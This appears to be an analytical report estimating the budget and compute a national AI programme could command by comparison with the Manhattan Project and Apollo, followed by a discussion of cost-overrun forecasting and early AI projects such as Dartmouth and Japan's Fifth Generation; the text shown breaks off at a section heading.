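The Manhattan Project looks much larger when measured by its share of economic output than by its price-adjusted cost. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project*, puts the project's $2 billion cost at around $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Anthropic alone now spends roughly that much on compute each year. But the project's peak share of output would come to $122 billion a year today, three times Anthropic's spending. The price-adjusted figure indicates what the same work would cost now, while the share of output is more useful for estimating what a much richer country could afford.

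### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Early estimates | $148 million, then $400 million to $500 million | $7 billion to $40 billion |
| Final cost | $2.2 billion (1942 to 1946) | $25.8 billion (1960 to 1973) |
| Peak workforce | 125,310 | About 410,000 |
| Peak share of US output | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Approval to first success | 2.5 years | 8 years |
| Known at the start | The physics of fission, but no proven way to make the fuel in bulk | The main technologies, but not the route to the Moon |

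Cost estimates for the atomic bomb rose quickly. When the Army offered General Leslie Groves the job of running the project in 1942, it told him the work would cost less than $100 million, according to a passage from his memoir in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives the original estimate as $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, told President Roosevelt that the bomb would cost $400 million, according to Wellerstein's *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011). Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts Bush's estimate at $500 million. The final cost was four to five times Bush's estimate.

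Groves's superior had assured him that the basic research and development were done. That was roughly true of the physics, but nobody had made bomb fuel on an industrial scale. The project therefore built plants for several production methods at once. It also went from the laboratory to full-size plants without building pilot plants, which led to shutdowns and "endless troubleshooting", according to Atomic Archive. Wellerstein (2013) calculated in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 per cent of the money was spent on producing fuel and only 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

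The workforce was divided in much the same way as the money. Los Alamos and its related sites had a couple of thousand people at most, out of a total of 125,310 in June 1944. Because people kept leaving, the Manhattan Project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, nearly five times its peak headcount. Construction crews at Hanford, where the project made plutonium, lost a fifth of their workers every month, the same share that a long software project loses in a year according to an estimate cited by Frederick Brooks.

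Apollo's early cost estimates varied more widely. *Chariots For Apollo*, a NASA history, records that in late 1960 the agency's first head, Keith Glennan, expected the program to cost $15 billion. In February 1961, a NASA committee estimated about $7 billion. The committee saw no need for major technological breakthroughs, but it had not settled whether to fly to the Moon directly or refuel in orbit on the way. In April, Glennan's successor, James Webb, told Congress the program would cost $20 billion to $40 billion.

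The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost* puts Apollo's final cost at $25.8 billion, including $5.2 billion for facilities, salaries and overhead. NASA's own total was $19.4 billion. Webb's estimate held up better than Bush's partly because he padded it. According to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, he did this so that NASA could still finish if Congress cut its budget, which it did. The programme had 376,700 contractor employees in 1965, and NASA had 36,000 staff by 1966.

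### From a share of output to a training run

Berg and Ho based their largest budget on NASA's peak share of output, which they put at 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion a year today. Their calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The government spends this amount every year for three years.
- Hardware takes 80 per cent of the money.
- A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second in the first year, which implies a price of about $45,000 for an H100 chip.
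- Chips improve by 30 per cent a year, so the three years together buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 times as much speed as the first year alone.
- All the chips work on one training run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent of their peak speed.
- The run uses 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed compared with 16-bit ones.

The result is:

$244 billion × 0.8 × 3.99 × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations per second

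1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

This is equivalent to about 17 million H100s, and the run would be nearly 6,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

The budget is on the generous side. According to the Congressional Research Service, Apollo itself peaked at 0.4 per cent of output in 1966, when it received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion. In proportion, the whole agency took about 0.6 per cent, not 0.8. Holding the peak share for three years is also generous, because neither programme stayed at its peak for long. The official history by Hewlett and Anderson, which a reader quotes below Wellerstein's article, gives the Manhattan Project's spending as $345 million in 1943, $939 million in 1944 and $610 million in 1945. (The Congressional Research Service dates the peak to 1946, but the same history shows only $281 million for that year.)

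Changing these two assumptions gives a threefold range:

| Share of output | Cost over three years | Operations in a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% every year | $732 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 0.6% every year | $549 billion | 8.9 × 10²⁸ |
| 0.4% every year | $366 billion | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |
| 0.4% at the peak, following the Manhattan Project's pattern | $246 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁸ |

A project would also struggle to give one run all its chips for 100 days. OpenAI used about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs in 2024. If a national project used a tenth of a year's computing this way, the largest budget would allow 4.3 × 10²⁸ operations. But the calculation is based on 2025 chips, and a project that began two years later would get about 1.7 times as much computing for the same money.

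### Chips and electricity

As a check, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales to American companies and assumed that the government pooled nearly all the chips. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. They estimated that this would allow a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. But under the assumptions of their budget calculation, the figure is 1.9 × 10²⁹, close to the 2 × 10²⁹ in their conclusion.

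The largest budget in the same projection includes $195 billion a year for hardware, and projected American purchases average $230 billion. The project would therefore need about 85 per cent of the supply, leaving little for anyone else, unless manufacturers expanded faster than expected. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out the effect of this demand on prices. They suggest that the government could put its own orders first under the Defense Production Act, much as the Manhattan Project used a top wartime priority rating.

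They estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, slightly more than the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant. This figure looks too low. Their stated inputs are 1,275 watts per chip, a tenth more for cooling and other overheads, 40 per cent utilisation, and chips that become 40 per cent more efficient each year. Efficiency gains on that scale would roughly halve the power needed by a fleet bought over three years:

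27 million × 1,275 watts × 1.1 ≈ 38 gigawatts, if every chip were an H100

38 ÷ 2 ≈ 19 gigawatts, with newer chips

19 × 0.4 ≈ 7.6 gigawatts, at 40 per cent utilisation

The last line is the doubtful one, because a chip waiting for data does no arithmetic but still draws a good deal of power. An earlier Epoch AI study didn't make this reduction. It allowed 1,700 watts for each H100, including cooling and networking, and calculated that Meta needed 27 megawatts to train Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times as large. With 8-bit numbers, 100 days of training instead of 72, and three years of improvement in chip efficiency, it would need about 23 gigawatts.

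Berg and Ho noted that 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity was planned for 2027, more than a 7.4-gigawatt site would need. They calculated that expanding the data-centre site at Abilene to that size would take about 2 per cent of Texas's generating capacity, while expanding the one at Homer City would take about 6 per cent of Pennsylvania's. At 19 gigawatts, those shares would rise to about 10 and 30 per cent. Epoch AI expected a single campus to reach 2 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 and considered more than 10 unlikely, though a network of sites could have 2 to 45.

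A single site probably couldn't supply enough electricity for the largest run, but that wouldn't rule out the project, because a run spread over 300 days needs only a third as many chips and as much power as a 100-day run. The smallest budget in the table would buy about 6 million H100-equivalents, which would draw about 4 gigawatts at full power.

Power could also take a larger share of the budget than Berg and Ho assumed. They put the cost of the generating plants at about $8 billion, whereas Epoch AI expected the infrastructure that powers the chips to cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips by 2030. Even if nothing else needed funding, that would leave 71 per cent of the budget for chips instead of 80, making the run about a tenth smaller.

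Training data is a less certain limit. Epoch AI estimated that the data available by 2030 would support runs of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² operations, so the largest national run could exceed the low end of that range. Delays in moving data between chips would not limit a run until about 3 × 10³⁰ operations.

### A company, a data centre and a training run

Comparisons between these ceilings and what companies spend often mix up a company's total investment, the price of one data centre and the cost of one training run. The amounts differ by factors of tens or hundreds:

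| What the money covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, which run to 2045 | $900.9 billion |
| One data-centre project that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering in 2024 | $100 billion |
| Anthropic's compute for a year, at the pace of the third quarter of 2026 | $39 billion |
| All of Anthropic's final training runs from January to September 2026, if they took the same share of research compute as at OpenAI or MiniMax | $1.2 billion to $2.8 billion |

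The data-centre figure comes from Meyer (2024), *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, which also reports an Epoch AI extrapolation in which the hardware for the most expensive model would cost $140 billion by 2030. Epoch AI's director called this "a naive extrapolation". The $140 billion is the price of buying the hardware. By the depreciation method that Cottier and colleagues used, a 100-day run on that hardware when new would cost about $12 billion.

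The best-known spending cap in AI forecasting comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines, which capped spending on one training run at 1 per cent of national output, or about $305 billion today. Berg and Ho's 0.8 per cent is a yearly budget for a whole project, so it implies much less spending on a single run. Over three years, that budget buys $586 billion of hardware. If the hardware loses its value evenly over four years, a 100-day run on all of it uses up about $40 billion of that value, or 0.13 per cent of a year's output.

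If Cotra's cap covers the price of the machines, it allows about half the hardware of the Apollo-sized project. If it covers only the machines' depreciation during the run, a 100-day run at the cap would need about $4.5 trillion of hardware, and the project would run short of chips and power long before it ran out of money. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, told Meyer that a model would have to be "quite good" to justify spending 1 per cent of national output on one run.

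Company budgets are approaching the historical maximums. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic's $39 billion a year is about a third of what the Manhattan Project's share of output would equal today, and a sixth of Berg and Ho's largest budget.

The budget allows a rough guess at the number of engineers. The 20 per cent that Berg and Ho set aside for everything except hardware comes to $49 billion a year. If a quarter of that went on staff at $330,000 each, the median that Cottier and colleagues estimated, the project could employ about 37,000 people, seven times as many as Anthropic employs. Pay has probably risen since, which would lower the number.

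With six or seven times Anthropic's staff and compute, and a parallelisation exponent of 0.6, the project would complete about three times as much research in a year. The exponent could be too high for an organisation of this size.

### Whether money can buy the result

A budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project doesn't guarantee a comparable result. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina argued that the bomb project succeeded because physicists had already worked out the principles of fission. Its goal was also narrow, and the first test explosion showed everyone that it had worked. By contrast, researchers don't understand the principles behind intelligence and don't agree on how they would recognise artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at every mental task.

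Their other three points are about circumstances. The war brought many of the world's best physicists together under military secrecy, the money was unprecedented, and fear of a German bomb made the work urgent. The point about money is now out of date. Martin and Halina saw no AI project with funding close to the Manhattan Project's, which they put at about $30 billion in the money of the time. The point about people still holds, because the leading AI researchers work for rival companies and a national project would have to persuade or compel them to work together.

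Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), accepted that principles have to come first. They argued that even if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its output on nuclear physics in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide up the problem. They called this a lack of "surface area", the number of places where people and money can be applied to a problem at once. By 1942 the bomb had become a list of separate tasks, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, and money could speed up each of them.

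They believed AI research could reach the same stage. Once it had a clear enough roadmap, a government could fund AGI as an engineering project and finish it within several years. They thought this had not happened yet but probably would eventually. They also allowed that AGI might depend on one last discovery that nobody could plan for, in which case a huge budget would never help much.

Levin and Maas proposed signs by which outsiders could tell that the roadmap had arrived. Several of them are now present, at least in part:

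- Progress depends heavily on capital. Compute costs more than everything else combined at several developers.
- Developers can estimate what extra resources will bring. Epoch AI describes the gains from larger training runs as consistent and predictable.
- Laboratories attract far more money. In 2020 none had even a few billion dollars a year, which Levin and Maas took as evidence that investors saw no clear path to AGI.

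By Levin and Maas's reasoning, the spending of 2026 is evidence that money now buys progress. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because companies also buy chips to serve customers, and people with large budgets can misjudge how close they are to their goal. As an example, Levin and Maas cite the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA, the US defence research agency, spent about $100 million a year on it from 1983 to 1993 in pursuit of something like AGI.

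It is harder to find a list of sub-problems that would add up to AGI once they were all solved. OpenAI spent a small share of its 2024 research compute on final training runs, which suggests that it was still searching for methods.

The dispute matters less to capacity forecasts for some goals than for others. A training run of 10²⁹ operations resembles the Manhattan Project's fuel plants in that engineers know how to build what it needs and can tell when it is finished. The resulting model's abilities are much less certain, and forecasters cannot calculate them from a share of output. The Manhattan Project dealt with its own uncertainty by paying for several methods in parallel, which was expensive but worked because each plant had the same measurable product.

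### What public science programmes spend

Other public programmes have had far smaller budgets than the bomb or Apollo. Levin and Maas give these yearly averages:

- The Human Genome Project spent about $400 million, in the money of 2020, for 13 years.
- CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent about $475 million for ten years to build the Large Hadron Collider.
- The ITER fusion reactor was expected to average just under $2 billion over 12 years of construction.

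Public AI programmes were no larger when Martin and Halina wrote. DARPA had announced $2 billion for AI over five years, and funding for national AI strategies ranged from millions of dollars to nearly $2 billion, spread over many technologies.

Some people have called for a European "CERN for AI". Running CERN's Large Hadron Collider costs more than $1 billion a year. An AI laboratory with $1 billion a year would have about a fortieth of what Anthropic spends on compute alone. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, its first year's budget would buy about 18,000 H100s, enough for a 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about six times the size of GPT-4's training run, and a thousandth of the run they calculated for a national project.

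## Correcting an estimate by the record of past large projects

A government funding a national AI programme would still depend on its planners' estimates, and large projects often cost far more than expected, as the Manhattan Project did. The last step of an estimate tries to correct for this by looking at how similar projects turned out. The usual measure is cost overrun, the difference between actual and estimated cost as a percentage of the estimate. An overrun figure means little without the date of the estimate, because planners revise their estimates as a project goes on.

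### Why planners underestimate

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then tried to remember how similar teams had done. About 40 per cent had given up, and the rest had all taken at least seven years. He didn't think the present team was any better. They carried on anyway and took eight years.

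*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) uses this story to explain a distinction that Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew in 1979. The team took the inside view in its first forecast, which means it reasoned from the details of the plan. Planners who do this list the steps, estimate each one and add them up, so the total leaves out any problem that nobody thought to list. In his second answer, the expert took the outside view, ignoring those details and looking at how a group of similar projects had turned out. He already knew those results when he made his first guess but hadn't used them.

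Kahneman and Tversky were describing honest mistakes. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, the planning researcher Flyvbjerg (2006) added that some planners deliberately understate costs to win approval, which he calls strategic misrepresentation. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) quote an American planner who repeatedly raised the passenger forecast for a transport project and lowered its cost estimate because a local politician wanted to win a federal grant. The politician blamed the staff when the actual figures were worse.

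Planners may also ignore the record because they think their project is unlike any other. According to *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013), that belief is one of the most reliable predictors of an unusually large overrun in computing projects. AI developers may be especially prone to it, since they often do attempt things nobody has done before.

### Reference class forecasting

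Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure:

1. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects. It should be large enough to show the range of outcomes, but similar enough to the new project to be relevant.
2. For each project, the forecaster collects the estimated and actual costs, in the same prices. The estimates should all come from the same stage of planning. Researchers who calculate official British margins compare final costs with the estimates at each approval point, according to the Department for Transport's *Peer review of optimism bias research report*.
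3. Dividing each actual cost by its estimate gives a distribution of ratios.
4. The forecaster places the new project in that distribution, near the middle unless there is good evidence that it differs from the rest.
5. The sponsor decides how likely the project should be to stay within budget. For an 80 per cent chance, the forecaster finds the ratio that 80 per cent of the class did not exceed, and multiplies the estimate by it.

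Collecting valid data is the hardest and slowest part, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). That paper describes a variant in which the planner's own estimate still counts for something:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (planner's estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. If projects in the class cost $7 billion on average, the planner expects $4 billion, and r is 0.6, the corrected estimate is $5.2 billion. If past estimates were worthless, r is zero and the forecaster uses the class average.

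The right level of certainty depends on the sponsor. Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain that an organisation with many projects can budget for the average, because savings on some will pay for overruns on others. A sponsor with one very large project usually wants at least 80 per cent certainty.

### A margin for a $1 billion project

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, published a distribution that can serve as an example. They collected 5,392 computing projects completed between 2002 and 2014, and had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677. The median project cost about what its planners had estimated, but 495 projects, or 10.6 per cent, cost more than twice as much. To these they fitted a power law, a curve on which extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve. Their exponent of 2.3 implies:

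chance that actual ÷ estimated cost exceeds x = 0.106 × (x ÷ 2)^(−1.3), for x above 2

For smaller overruns, an earlier fit in the same paper implies a chance of about 0.5 × x^(−2.2). The two formulas nearly agree where they meet, since the second gives 10.9 per cent at x = 2. A sponsor who wants a 95 per cent chance of staying within budget needs the ratio that only 5 per cent of projects exceed:

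0.106 × (x ÷ 2)^(−1.3) = 0.05, so x ≈ 3.6

| Chance of staying within budget | Budget for a project estimated at $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 50% | $1.0 billion |
| 80% | $1.5 billion |
| 90% | $2.1 billion |
| 95% | $3.6 billion |
| 99% | $12 billion |

Few sponsors would set aside $12 billion for a $1 billion project, so the last row is more useful as a reason to decide in advance when to abandon the project.

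The example's estimate of $1 billion is larger than any in the sample, where the largest was $594 million and the average was $6.6 million. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference between the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the projects, but with an average that low, the largest third must begin below $20 million. The paper also gives the share of projects in the tail as 26.5 per cent, which doesn't match 495 out of 4,677. If the higher share were right, 90 per cent certainty would take $4.2 billion.

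The true distribution may well be worse. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers contacted provided data, and those were probably the better-run ones. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects, which is like leaving out the 40 per cent of teams in Kahneman's story that gave up.

### Why an average overrun misleads

The average cost overrun in the 2022 sample was 80 per cent, although the typical project had none. Under the fitted curve, the projects that more than doubled in cost ended up at 8.7 times their estimates on average. Without them, the sample's average ratio of final cost to estimate would be about 1.0. A single job to customise office software, which had a budget of $1,500 and ended up costing $425,000, adds 6 percentage points to the average overrun, because the average gives every project equal weight, including those costing hundreds of millions.

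*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found a similar pattern in 1,471 projects that cost $167 million on average. The average cost overrun was 27 per cent, but one project in six went over budget by an average of 200 per cent and over schedule by almost 70 per cent. These projects add about 33 points to the overall average, so the others must have come in about 8 per cent under budget on average. Public agencies ran 92 per cent of the projects, and 83 per cent were in the United States, though the researchers saw little difference between these and the rest.

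A survey in *Double Whammy* (2013) also shows two distinct groups. The 30 to 40 per cent of projects that got out of control overran by 156 per cent, while the others overran by 18 per cent. If 35 per cent got out of control, the average overrun for the whole survey is 66 per cent, which is far from the figure for either group.

The 2011 and 2022 averages differ by a factor of three, although some of the same researchers collected both samples. Different kinds of project may explain part of this, but averages from such distributions are also unstable. With an exponent of 2.3, the average is finite but the variance is not, so one extreme project can shift the average even in a large sample. Above about seven times the estimate, the best-fitting exponent falls below 2, and a distribution with that exponent has no finite average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the average overrun for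 IT projects "does not exist", a stronger claim than their main fit supports.

They suggest that extreme overruns happen when trouble in one component spreads to others. They tested this by simulating a system of 300 components. Most had few or no connections, but one was connected to 75 others. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component overran and passed the same overrun to everything that depended on it. The total costs roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5. This shows that spreading trouble can produce extreme overruns, but not that it did so in the real projects. The researchers took the largest possible overrun from their own data and assumed that problems spread at full strength.

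### Disputes about the numbers

In 1994 the Standish Group, an American research firm, reported that software projects overran by an average of 189 per cent. For years this was the most widely quoted figure for overruns, and government reports on software development used it as a benchmark. Jørgensen and Moløkken argued in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* that there were good reasons to doubt it, partly because other surveys gave much lower figures. They had earlier found, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, that 60 to 80 per cent of projects ran over on effort or schedule, but by only 30 to 40 per cent on average.

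That review gives the Standish overrun as 89 per cent, not 189. The two are easy to confuse because a project that overruns by 89 per cent costs 189 per cent of its estimate. A project estimated at $1 billion would cost $1.89 billion with an 89 per cent overrun and $2.89 billion with a 189 per cent overrun.

Standish's own figure then dropped to 142 per cent in 1996, while the share of failed projects rose from 31 to 40 per cent. According to InfoQ, a software news site, the company's founder, Jim Johnson, was concerned and held back the 1996 survey while he investigated. He attributed the drop to changes in how companies developed software, but some readers suspected an undisclosed change of method. By comparison, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant trend in overruns over the 13 years of their data.

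The argument over transport projects was much angrier. In Flyvbjerg's data, 86 per cent of large transport projects cost more than estimated, and costs across the whole sample averaged 28 per cent above the estimates. TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises* reports that the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui called his work "akin to being fake news".

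One of the critics' objections was that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the budget at the decision to build, instead of the later budget at the signing of contracts. If a project has a budget of $1 billion at approval and $1.2 billion at contract, and ends up costing $1.3 billion, the overrun is 30 per cent by the first measure and 8 per cent by the second. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the contract budget is right for judging builders, but the approval budget is right for judging whether the people who approved the project knew what it would cost. A capacity forecast has the same purpose, so the earlier starting point suits it better.

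The critics also cited an Australian study by the Grattan Institute, a think tank, in which only 34 per cent of 542 projects overran. Flyvbjerg and colleagues pointed out that the institute had removed 56 outliers and assumed no early overrun wherever early figures were missing. In a set of 51 projects for which the institute gathered the data by hand, 65 per cent overran, by 52 per cent on average.

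The other main objection was about what causes overruns. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blamed changes in scope and complexity, and said that no evidence supported delusion and deception as the main causes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that honest errors should fall about equally on both sides of the estimate, and that the transport data were strong evidence against this. They see scope changes as a symptom, because planners keep failing to allow for them. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) responded in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for this psychological explanation rests on methodological artefacts.

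Lopsided errors show that transport estimates are too low, but they can't show why. If governments tend to approve the projects that look cheapest, they will pick many whose planners honestly underestimated the cost. The interviews prove that some planners lied, but not how many. Flyvbjerg's own test also finds no bias in computing projects, since his 2022 sample had about as many underruns as overruns. The main danger in those projects is the rare disaster, which a forecaster can allow for without knowing what causes it.

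### Whether the method improves forecasts

Most tests apply the method to finished projects, but *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examines real forecasts from the United Kingdom, which made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. An earlier official review of 50 public projects had found an average overrun of 38 per cent. For 39 transport projects that the government approved after the change, the average was 5 per cent. Each budget was meant to have a 50 per cent chance of being enough, and 62 per cent of the projects stayed within budget.

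The improvement is smaller than it looks. The earlier review covered public procurement in general, not just transport. The method also adds a margin to the budget, which lowers the overrun even if the project costs just as much. And 68 American transport projects that didn't use the method overran by only 8 per cent on average. But the American budgets were supposed to be safer than the British ones, with a 70 per cent chance of being enough, and only 53 per cent of the projects met them. When Park raised the British budgets to the same level of certainty, those projects came in 5 per cent under budget on average. The difference between the countries was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level overall (p = 0.03), but not for roads alone (p = 0.09).

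The margin corrected the average, but individual forecasts remained poor, with British results ranging from 58 per cent under budget to 176 per cent over. Park also measured costs only after full design and left out cancelled projects.

A planner who expects a correction can lower the first estimate to cancel it out. Flyvbjerg therefore expected little from the method where political pressure was the main problem. Kahneman told Park that the method could still help if independent agencies did the checking. A large margin may also tempt managers to spend it.

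Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers and found the evidence mostly favourable, with some exceptions:

- In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method was the most accurate before the design stage, but statistical models did better once detailed designs existed.
- A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no clear reason to switch, because the existing estimates were already good.
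- For 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones, with no overall economic gain.

### The Human Genome Project

Some large technical projects do keep to their budgets. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years, for about $3 billion. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, it finished in 2003, two years early, and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 prices, 10 per cent less than estimated.

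Several features probably helped. Managers could measure progress in letters read and errors made, so they knew how much work was left. Laboratories in several countries could work on different stretches of DNA at the same time, so a delay at one didn't stop the others. The project also spent its early years on maps, smaller genomes and better machines, and left most of the human sequencing until it was much cheaper.

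The Human Genome Project's standard for completion was also flexible. The 2003 version left out about 8 per cent of the genome, which the methods of the time couldn't read reliably. Researchers filled the gaps in 2022, so if the plan had required every letter, the project would have finished 17 years after its 2005 target.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe similar discipline at Emirates Bank, which replaced its core banking system during a merger. The merger doubled the size of the project, but the project cost only 18 per cent more and took 7 per cent longer than first estimated. The managers divided the work into modules, resisted changes of scope and kept the team together.

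### Which class does an AI project belong to?

An AI project can involve all three kinds of work. Building a data centre is construction, writing the training code is software development, and finding a method that works is research. The choice of class has a large effect on the margin, even when the forecaster budgets only for the average overrun:

| Reference class | Average overrun | Budget for a project estimated at $1 billion |
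|---|---|---|
| IT, 2011 sample | 27% | $1.27 billion |
| Large transport projects | 28% | $1.28 billion |
| Rail | 40% | $1.40 billion |
| IT in private companies, 2022 sample | 40% | $1.40 billion |
| Dams | 96% | $1.96 billion |
| IT in the public sector, 2022 sample | 110% | $2.10 billion |
| Olympic Games | 157% | $2.57 billion |

The two rows from the 2022 sample suggest that a national AI programme needs a much larger margin than a company, but a few extreme projects may account for the difference. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference between the tails of the government and company data.

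Narrowing the class doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study of 52 projects in which forecasts became more accurate as the class matched the new project more closely, but less reliable because fewer projects qualified. There are thousands of "IT projects", most of them nothing like a frontier laboratory's, but there may be only two or three "training runs of a new kind of model at ten times the previous scale".

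One compromise is to divide the budget and use a different class for each part. Suppose a $1 billion project spends $600 million on a data centre and $400 million on software. With rail as a rough stand-in for the construction, and the 2022 average for the software:

$600 million × 1.4 + $400 million × 1.8 = $1.56 billion

A forecaster can add averages in this way, but not the budgets that give 80 per cent certainty. If the overruns were independent, the two parts would seldom both overrun badly, so the sum of their budgets would be larger than necessary. But a late data centre also delays the software, so the parts tend to overrun together.

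Research is the hardest part of an AI project to match with past projects. Cantarelli and colleagues list no average for research projects, and famous cases are a poor substitute because their results differ so much. The genome project came in 10 per cent under its estimate, while the Manhattan Project came in more than 300 per cent over Vannevar Bush's. Installing thousands of identical chips resembles the later years of the genome project, when laboratories repeated a known process and could count the results, but the search for a new training method has no such unit of progress.

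A laboratory can stay within its research budget by stopping when the money runs out, so it would record no cost overrun even if the model was much weaker than planned. For that kind of project, forecasters would need a reference class that shows what each team set out to achieve with a fixed budget and what it had achieved when the money ran out.

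## How estimates for AI projects have turned out

A few AI projects are documented well enough to compare their planners' goals with what the projects had achieved when the time or money ran out. Cost overruns are a poor measure of how accurate the estimates for research projects were, because the sponsor usually fixes the budget in advance and a project that falls short achieves less than planned.

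### A summer at Dartmouth

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked for ten men and two months to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. Historians credit the proposal with introducing the field's name.

The 1955 Dartmouth proposal was for ten people to work for two months, or 20 person-months. At nominal ratings, COCOMO II estimates that much effort for a program of about 5,700 lines. Turing's figures from five years earlier implied 4,000 person-years for a machine that could play the imitation game, 2,400 times the Dartmouth figure.

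In the Dartmouth proposal, four researchers thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of the problems in a summer. That claim is more cautious than the proposal's reputation as one of the great underestimates suggests, and it doesn't promise a thinking machine. The proposal gave no test of what would count as a significant advance, so nobody can be sure whether they fell short, or by how much.

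According to *Dartmouth workshop*, Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation, the project's sponsor, met McCarthy and Claude Shannon in June 1955 and was unsure whether he could find money for such a visionary project. The workshop took place in the summer of 1956, but the participants came for different lengths of time and mostly worked on their own ideas. If ten people each stay for two weeks, they supply about 5 person-months of work, instead of the 20 they would supply in two months. McCarthy later wrote *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) to explain how far the summer was the beginning of AI.

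The proposal rested on a conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Writing that description was most of the job, and even if the conjecture is true, it gives no basis for estimating how long the description would be.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) spent three years studying what computers of the 1990s should be like. In 1982 it set up an institute, with private companies as partners, to build them in about ten years. The engineers combined parallel processing with logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows from them.

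*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project received ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers. If the staff stayed at 100 for the whole decade, they put in roughly 1,000 person-years. The funding comes to more than $400,000 per person-year, so a large share of it must have gone to hardware and outside contracts.

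The schedule held up fairly well. The main work ended in 1992, and the institute spent another year finishing and evaluating it. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) gives March 1995 as the completion date, perhaps because it includes follow-up work. Even that date would make the project only about three years late.

Whether Japan's Fifth Generation computer project met its goal depends on which account of that goal is right. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls it a commercial failure. It says MITI planned to sell the machines by 1991, but hardly anyone in Japan or abroad wanted them, even after the ministry gave the software away. Nakamura and Shibuya argue that the government was paying for basic research to benefit researchers everywhere, and never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive.

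Technical reviewers judged Japan's Fifth Generation project more favorably than the market did. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised the engineers for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for the enormous gains they got from parallelism. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven thought the plan was the most valuable part, because the Japanese had gathered expert opinion from around the world and built a consensus on it. His praise for the planning is not evidence that the planners' forecast was right.

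Both sides can be correct. The engineers built working parallel inference machines, and few people had a use for them. Asia Business Daily blames the difficulty of programming the machines and competition from ordinary processors such as Intel's 80286, which came out in the year the project began. A long project that commits to special hardware is exposed to this kind of competition. Suppose its design would be ten times as fast as an ordinary computer on the day work starts, and ordinary computers double in speed every two years:

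log₂(10) × 2 years ≈ 6.6 years

The advantage would disappear before a ten-year project finished, even if every engineer met every deadline. A planner who estimates only the project's own work will not predict this.

### Strategic Computing

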